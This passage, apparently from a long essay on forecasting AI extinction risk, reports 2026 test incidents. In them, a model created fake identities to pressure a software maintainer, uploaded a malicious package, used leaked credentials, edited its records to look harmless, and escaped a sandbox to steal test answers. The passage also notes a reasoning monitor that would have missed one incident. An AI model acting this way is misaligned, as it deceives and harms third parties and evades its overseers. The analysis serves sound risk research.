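The events of 2026 are more directly relevant to another of the study's questions, about whether AI systems would be found to have deceived people by 2030.

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave several AI models a hacking exercise in a simulated network. It let them use the real internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 then tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. After a public challenge, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

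AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs.

Anthropic also found in its own records that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, which it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth incident. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

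The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. Anthropic changed its assessment in September. When its researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model generally kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The September assessment gave forecasters much more reason to worry than the July one.

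Similarly, UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked in simulated versions of the test, even where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less marked results.

The test conditions still limit what these cases show. The testers had asked for hacking, as Semafor points out, and had removed safeguards that the public versions have. In some of UK AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed, though nobody had told it to deceive a real person.

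### Did these events answer the deception question?

The question about deception can resolve positively in any of three ways.

| What would count by 2030 | Evidence from 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| An official or company inquiry finds that a system from a top-three laboratory may have deceived its developers or deployers, after an action its designers didn't intend | Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer, who was neither | Arguable |
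| Such a system does at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel of experts finds that it hid its plans | UK AISI found no real-world harm, and Anthropic's September assessment found no attempt at concealment | Not shown |
| A top laboratory publicly reports that its own state-of-the-art system behaved deceptively | Anthropic described Mythos 5's conduct in the UK test as seriously dishonest | Yes |

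The condition therefore seems to have been met more than three years before the deadline. Anthropic's September assessment alone might not have been enough, because recklessness and biased reasoning aren't the same as deception. Its October assessment of the UK test is much clearer evidence.

In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model. This is weaker evidence that the forecast condition was met, because the question requires the laboratory itself to report increased deception. OpenAI's head of safety said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, but The Wall Street Journal reported the increase in deception.

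On a literal reading, the condition may have been met much earlier. OpenAI's 2024 safety report on its o1 model classed a small share of the model's answers as deceptive. The interviewee who suggested the question imagined something more serious, in which an AI system in ordinary use did something bad or deceptive and an investigation concluded that it wasn't a mistake. Under the final wording, a laboratory's report about a harmless test counts. A forecaster who pictured the original scenario could reasonably decide that it still hasn't happened.

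### Power-seeking without a shutdown

The power-seeking question, which has a deadline of 2050, requires more than developers shutting down an expensive AI system. The system must first do at least one of the following on its own initiative:

- obtain a large amount of computing power
- open or take over a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- try to manipulate people into acting for it
- infiltrate the controls of infrastructure or a factory
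- acquire or interfere with weapons
- spread itself, or get around attempts to restrict it
- hack other systems

Mythos 5 clearly tried to manipulate people. In the incident with the Python package, it also tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It is less clear whether its hacking counts under the forecast conditions, because the testers had told it to hack something, though not the systems it attacked. OpenAI's models had gone further in a separate test. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* describes how they escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test.

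Similar behaviour has occurred outside testing. Anthropic describes an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer to coerce him into accepting its code, which he had rejected.

The behaviour the question describes has appeared, but the question probably hasn't resolved positively because the shutdown it requires is missing. UK AISI ended its tests within about an hour of the alert and cut off internal access to the most capable models, but it hadn't developed those models. Anthropic responded with new tests, monitoring and training. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model comes closer to a shutdown, but delaying or cancelling a release isn't the same as disabling a system, and the reported problems don't clearly match the list.

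This exposes a weakness in the question. If no such shutdown happened by 2050, the experts would on average multiply their extinction forecasts by 0.6, which would take 16.8% down to about 10%. But there could be no shutdown either because AI systems never sought power or because they did and their developers kept running them, and the second case would offer little reassurance.

### How people responded

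Testers and developers mostly changed how they run tests. UK AISI promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for similar incidents, commissioned an independent investigation from METR, and set stricter requirements for its testing partners. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

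These measures should make another accident during testing less likely, but they do less to change models' tendency to take harmful actions. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement, though it is cautious about how well such simulations predict real behaviour. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. However, another monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the incident with the Python package, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

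Thubron reports that OpenAI's incident led to a bipartisan bill that would give the US government a "kill switch" for AI. Liu and Gold (2026) report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that AI companies were meeting White House officials about government reviews of advanced models before release on the same day that UK AISI disclosed its findings. The meeting can't have been a response to the disclosure, but the incident may have strengthened the case for reviews.

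This reaction was better than in the study's most pessimistic scenarios, where AI systems do great harm and people achieve almost nothing in response. Responding was also much easier, because nobody had to give up a system that banks or hospitals depended on, and the people responsible could stop the runs as soon as they noticed a problem.

### Did extinction forecasts move?

In the study, a positive answer on deception would have multiplied the superforecasters' extinction forecasts by 3.2 on average and the experts' by 1.1. Those multipliers would raise the superforecasters' average base forecast from 0.25% to 0.8% and the experts' from 16.8% to about 18.5%.

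The superforecasters' average relative risk of 3.2 is a poor guide to how much any one of them should have changed their forecast. A person who gave deception the group's average probability of 32% could have a relative risk of at most 1 / 0.32, or about 3.1. Across all the questions for 2030, the middle half of the superforecasters' relative risks ranged only from 1 to 1.5, so a few large answers probably pulled up the average. The experts' predicted change is so small that rounding could hide it, since someone who moved from 17% to 18.5% might say "a bit under 20%" both times.

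A proper test would ask the same people again. McCaslin and colleagues did so in early 2024 and found two increases, but they couldn't tell whether recent events or the exercise itself had caused them. That survey also took place two years before the incidents of 2026.

Public statements don't show that forecasters have raised their estimates of extinction risk. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He commented during a public uproar over a colleague's resignation post, which had more than 110 million views. But Axios also notes that prominent figures in AI had given similar estimates for years. Far more people had heard such forecasts by then.

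Even a clear rise in the forecasts would be hard to attribute to the incidents, because AI systems were also becoming more capable. Axios points to large advances in their autonomy, hacking ability and usefulness for AI research. If someone's forecast went from 2% in 2025 to 4% at the end of 2026, those advances could explain the whole increase. A forecast that stayed at 2% would be just as ambiguous, because the incidents might have raised it while the political response lowered it.

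Forecasts can also move before the event that was supposed to move them. Suppose someone in 2023 gives deception a 30% chance and says it would double her extinction forecast from 1% to 2%. Her forecast without it must then be about 0.57%. As laboratories publish worrying test results, she comes to think that deception is 90% likely:

0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 0.57% ≈ 1.86%

When a report finally settles the question, her forecast rises only from 1.86% to 2%. Comparing her forecasts from the week before and the week after would show almost no effect, even though she did exactly what she said she would.

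Researchers could partly solve these problems by comparing forecasters who had predicted different reactions. Suppose two forecasters both started at 1%, and one had said that deception would double her forecast while the other had said it would make no difference. If they are now at 3% and 1.5%, general progress in AI might explain the 50% increase they share, and the remaining doubling would match the first forecaster's prediction. However, she might react more strongly to all news about AI.

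## Why these forecasts are rare and how far they can be trusted

Hardly anyone has yet said in advance how an early loss of control would change their forecast of extinction, so researchers have too few of these forecasts to compare how forecasters react to real incidents.

### Few people have answered the questions

McCaslin and colleagues posted ten questions on Metaculus in August 2024. These and the similar questions on Manifold have received few answers. The figures below are from different dates, so some of the counts will have grown.

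| Question | Site | People | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused extinction before 2100 | Metaculus | 76 | 2% |
| Insufficient policy response, if AI kills over a million people before 2050 | Metaculus | 34 | 80% |
| Administrative disempowerment before 2030 | Metaculus | 16 | 7.9% |
| Administrative disempowerment before 2030 | Manifold | 5 | 34% |
| Power-seeking AI system shut down before 2050 | Manifold | 8 | 66% |
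| Extinction, depending on earlier events | Manifold | 2 | 34% after administrative disempowerment, 8% without it |

Some other conditional questions have attracted more forecasters. On Metaculus, 142 people have answered *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), and they put the chance at 2%. On another question, 433 people have forecast whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a failure of AI.

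Neither of two related exercises repeated the question about lockouts, and no larger survey appears to have done so. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert, assuming that AI abilities would advance rapidly by 2030, gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, asked professional forecasters and subject experts to work through four scenarios for 2030 and look for policies that would reduce the risk from misaligned AI.

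Forecasters have also written few questions about AI alignment and harms from AI more broadly. McCaslin and colleagues collected 265 existing questions about AI, nearly all from Metaculus and Manifold, and labelled them by topic. Almost half of the labels (48%) were for AI progress and investment, while 12% were for alignment and 7% for harms from AI. Because a question could have several labels, the shares of questions on alignment and harms were somewhat higher, at 18% and 10%. Among the questions from the expert interviews, alignment and harms each received 20% of the labels. The researchers found only two existing questions about AI systems that seek power or deceive people.

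### Why there are so few

Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, and anyone who bets on survival has to wait until 2100 to be paid. Suppose a market prices extinction after a lockout at 34 cents on the dollar, and a trader is sure the true probability is close to zero. She can pay 66 cents for a contract that pays $1 in 2100 if humanity survives, but a savings account at 4% interest would turn the same 66 cents into about $12 by then.

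Her bet is also void if no lockout happens by 2030, in which case she gets her 66 cents back without interest. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter, argues that in conditional markets generally, a trader who can earn 4% elsewhere has little reason to correct even a badly wrong price if there is a good chance that the bet won't count.

These obstacles would matter a lot in a market for real money, but we can only infer that they help explain the neglect, and they can't fully explain it. The question about whether a lockout will happen before 2030 is unconditional and will have an answer in a few years, yet it had attracted only 16 people on Metaculus. The question about extinction after AGI faces both obstacles and attracted 142.

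Effort is a better-documented obstacle. For each question, a forecaster has to estimate the probability of the event and then the probability of extinction if it happens. McCaslin and colleagues report that experts readily suggested events in interviews but were much less willing to rate them afterwards. Experts are short of time, have less practice than superforecasters at producing many forecasts quickly, and may not care about earning points on a website. The researchers also suspect, but haven't tested, that their questions are less fun than most because they are long and technical. The lockout question, for example, has five separate criteria with thresholds.

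Forecasting sites also do little to encourage people to take the trouble. They mostly reward accurate answers to whichever questions people choose, and when the study came out they did not reward questions for being informative. Seven superforecasters rated some of the most popular AI questions, such as whether a language model would beat a top chess player by the end of 2028. For events by 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative about extinction. (The advantage would still be about sixfold without the outlier's score on lockouts.)

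Two more explanations are plausible but rest on inference. Large surveys often ask about extinction and permanent disempowerment together, so their organisers may feel they have covered the subject. Some researchers also doubt that the exact figure matters. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt writes that people probably shouldn't act very differently if they think a takeover has a 10% chance of causing extinction rather than a 90% chance, because a takeover would be terrible either way. This view may have discouraged surveys, though nobody has shown that it did. It is also a better reason to neglect the last step, from takeover to extinction, than the earlier ones. A government deciding whether to treat a lockout as an emergency would want to know how much the lockout raises the chance of a takeover.

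### Coherent answers and accurate ones

McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often started by giving a higher probability to extinction and the condition both happening than to extinction alone, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. When the survey's prompt didn't fix the problem, the researchers asked for further revisions.

Removing a contradiction doesn't show which answer was wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% for extinction, 20% for a lockout, and 10% for extinction after a lockout. Her last two answers imply at least a 2% chance of extinction. She could make her answers coherent by doubling her base forecast, which would make the relative risk 5, or by halving her probability of a lockout, which would leave the relative risk at 10. The second change would make a lockout look twice as alarming as the first.

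Market prices can contradict one another too. The Manifold market that gave extinction a 34% chance after a lockout and 8% without one also gave it a 45% chance if developers shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2050 and 13% if they don't. Separate markets put the chance of the lockout at 34% and, in Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?*, the chance of the shutdown at 66%. Each set of prices implies a base forecast:

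Lockout: 0.34 × 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.08 ≈ 17%

Shutdown: 0.66 × 0.45 + 0.34 × 0.13 ≈ 34%

The two numbers should be equal. Some of the gap may exist because the prices come from different days, but the main market also had only two traders, so hardly anyone was there to notice the contradiction and profit from it.

The superforecasters' answers in *Conditional Trees* also changed a lot between the one-minute round and the main survey. For events by 2030, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.37 for the probability of the event and only 0.2 for the probability of extinction if the event happened. The conditional forecasts for 2050 and 2070 were much steadier, with a correlation of 0.92. In a group this small, one or two extreme answers that stay the same can produce a correlation that high, so it is weak evidence that people find the later questions easier.

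Steady, coherent answers could still be wrong. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of up to two years. In one large comparison that helped establish the superforecasters' reputation, the average question was open for 214 days. McCaslin and colleagues cite a study in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead did better than simple extrapolation on some types of question, but were far less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead. Nobody has comparable evidence for forecasts that reach to 2100.

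There is even less evidence about conditional forecasts, partly because researchers can score one only if its condition comes true. If they ask 200 questions whose conditions each have a 10% chance, they can expect to score about 20. McCaslin and colleagues say they don't know whether people make such forecasts accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried the method on baseball games, whose results arrive quickly, but *Conditional Trees* leaves the comparison with those results to future work.

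In a more playful test, Manifold's users played a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors against a user called Tumbles, who chose each move in advance. For each possible move, traders bet on whether Manifold's users would win the match if they played it, and they played the move with the highest price. They won 4–3, but players who chose at random would win such a match about half the time, so the result is almost no evidence that the prices were accurate.

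### What a market price would show

Market prices wouldn't show that traders expected a lockout to cause extinction, even if thousands of well-informed people traded and extinction traded at a far higher price after a lockout than without one.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight imagines that Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, is considering firing Elon Musk. One market forecasts Tesla's share price if she fires him, and another forecasts it if she doesn't. Traders think replacing Musk would raise the price slightly, but they have also heard a rumour that Denholm hates him and might try to destroy Tesla to ruin him. Firing him would make the rumour more believable, so traders may expect a lower price if she does. In the same way, a lockout could raise forecasts of extinction by revealing that companies had been careless with AI, even if the lockout itself didn't add to the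 danger.

Cancelled bets cause another distortion when the market decides what happens. In Dynomight's example, coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). Whichever coin has the higher price when trading ends gets flipped, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund. Coin A is the better choice given what people know at the start. But suppose that before trading ends, everyone will learn which way coin B always lands. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, it will be flipped, and its buyers will win. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get their money back. They can hardly lose, so they will pay much more than 60 cents for coin B.

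Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, set up this market, and the price of coin B rose to about 90%.

*Futarchy's Minor Flaw* is a reply to Dynomight by the economist Robin Hanson, who invented futarchy, a proposal to make political decisions using conditional markets. Hanson agrees that the price of coin B is misleading, but argues that the problem arises only when new information appears after traders set a price and before somebody makes the decision. Organisers can avoid this by allowing trades from people who know the decision-maker's information, and by announcing the time of the decision just beforehand. The price then already reflects whatever the decision-maker knows, so the decision reveals nothing new. If nobody knows when the decision will come, organisers can run a market before each possible date and include waiting as an option.

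Hanson's solution seems workable when an identifiable group makes a choice at a known time, such as a parliament voting on whether to bar AI systems from controlling bank accounts. But a lockout is not a decision that anyone schedules or consults a market about, and a company that knows its AI systems are unsafe has good reason not to reveal this by trading. Traders would therefore learn something from the lockout itself, and the price would reflect both what they learned and any harm the lockout did.

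Dynomight also considers running separate markets for different circumstances. For example, one pair of markets could compare extinction with and without a lockout in worlds where evaluators had already found dangerous capabilities in leading AI systems. If a lockout matters only because it reveals such capabilities, the two prices should be almost the same. Dynomight dislikes this method because it works only if the organisers include every shared cause and leave out anything the lockout causes. Even so, an incomplete comparison could show whether one cause explains much of the difference.

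### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on forecasts of extinction from AI. They do not object to such forecasts as research. But they argue that a government must justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and they think nobody can justify any particular number well enough for that purpose.

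Forecasters can't estimate the probability of human extinction from AI by counting similar past events, as car insurers do with accidents, because no past event is similar enough. They also have no well-tested theory of technological progress and politics to rely on. Scientists can estimate the risk from huge asteroids, by contrast, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small impacts to large ones.

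This leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction from AI a chance of 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero. These estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, even though participants had months to try to persuade one another.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think track records can show whose extinction forecasts are right. Someone who has predicted elections well may know nothing useful about extinction. They also argue that the usual scoring methods barely penalise people who exaggerate tiny risks. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a common scoring rule would need about 100 million forecasts to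 show that the first is better.

That number is so large mainly because very few of the forecasts are about rare events. Researchers could learn much faster by asking only about those. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of that:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

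Researchers can therefore find out whether someone exaggerates small risks in general, but not whether that person exaggerates the risk of extinction from AI, which may be unlike all 300 events. The lack of similar events is the strongest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, and the difficulty with scoring supports it less than they suggest.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some biases could push the other way, but Narayanan and Kapoor set these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want governments to restrict AI.

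The best reply comes from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, who points out that the uncertainty also applies to their own claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk to humanity's survival. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would raise it. The reader accepts their recommendation of policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, but adds that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

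Governments still have to judge the risk if they ignore the forecasts, though that doesn't make the forecasts any more accurate. Some decisions hardly depend on that judgement. A country that keeps a simple backup payment system will benefit whenever ordinary software fails, however likely extinction would be after a lockout. Banning AI from banking would be much more expensive, so the case for a ban may depend on the size of the risk, and the forecasts are too uncertain to settle the matter.

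Another reader warns that even accurate forecasts could be misread. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that engineers would deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but the engineers would still need to deflect it. A low forecast of extinction after a lockout might similarly depend on the forecaster's confidence that governments would respond well.

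Relative risks may be somewhat less vulnerable to this criticism than base forecasts, because a bias that doubles both a person's base forecast and their conditional forecast leaves the ratio unchanged. In *Conditional Trees*, the experts' average base forecast was 67 times the superforecasters', but most superforecasters had a relative risk close to 1 after a lockout, and the experts averaged 1.9. Two groups can still agree on a ratio and both be wrong, and a government would also want to know whether the event doubles a risk of 0.01% or one of 10%.

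### What might make the forecasts better

Researchers could ask about nearer outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which researchers can check within a few years. But outcomes that are easy to check may not matter much. When they wrote, more than 1,300 people on Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it unimportant for policy, because the question defines parity by how well a machine answers exam questions in physics, mathematics and computer science.

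The outcomes that forecasters can check by 2030 are also only weak evidence about extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, at least half of the participants in each group had a question whose answer would be at least 5–10% as informative as knowing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Such an answer would be useful, but most of their uncertainty would remain.

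Nearer outcomes might be more useful for testing the individual steps between a lockout and extinction. For example, researchers could ask whether people in a country that suffers a lockout will regain control of the affected system within a year. If a lockout happened, they could soon score the answers, and the result would be evidence about whether a partial loss of control tends to become complete.

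Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say, so it doesn't require waiting for any outcome. If each forecaster expects the others to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to look for the truth too. In tests with questions about the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

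The method is especially useful for conditional forecasts because organisers can pay people even if the condition never comes true. The superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* already had to predict the experts' answers as well as giving their own, although they received a fixed payment.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that reciprocal scoring would work for extinction. The method works only if extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess one another's answers. Extra effort may not help if there is little evidence to find. And now that the 2022 tournament's medians are public, forecasters can start from those numbers and barely adjust them, which might make their forecasts more alike without making them more accurate.

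A larger sample would also show how common the outlier's view is among superforecasters in general. If one person in ten believed that a lockout multiplies the risk by 100, and everyone else had a relative risk of 1, the average would be about 11. If only one in a hundred believed it, the average would be about 2. Eight people are too few to show which is closer to the truth, but several hundred would be enough. Adding a question about lockouts to a survey that already asks about extinction would be fairly easy.

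More answers wouldn't settle how to summarise them. When 44 people had answered lbiii's question about extinction on Metaculus, the median was 1% and the mean was 19.1%. A larger group also wouldn't remove a bias that most of its members share. In a forum discussion, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, Josh Rosenberg, who helped lead the *Conditional Trees* project, says that finding people who forecast AI accurately is one of the big remaining challenges. He also mentions that it is difficult to fit conditional forecasts to decision-makers' needs.

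Language models could supply many more forecasts at little cost, including on the later questions in a series, by which point human forecasters often lose interest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that the percentage of questions a model answers correctly is a poor measure of its skill, because it depends on how hard the questions are. Metaculus therefore compares AI systems with people on the same questions.

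Even if AI systems matched skilled people in such comparisons, that wouldn't show that they can forecast extinction, because researchers can score only questions whose answers become known fairly soon. These systems have also learned from text that includes people's forecasts, and may partly repeat them. A misaligned system might also have a reason to give misleading answers about the danger from AI.

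A safer use of language models would be to test whether conditional forecasting works at all. Researchers could have them make 10,000 conditional forecasts about the next three months, on subjects such as elections, court cases and company results. If one condition in ten came true, the researchers would have about 1,000 forecasts to score. They could also give people a sample of the same questions and check which ways of asking produced the most accurate answers, then use those methods for questions about lockouts and extinction.
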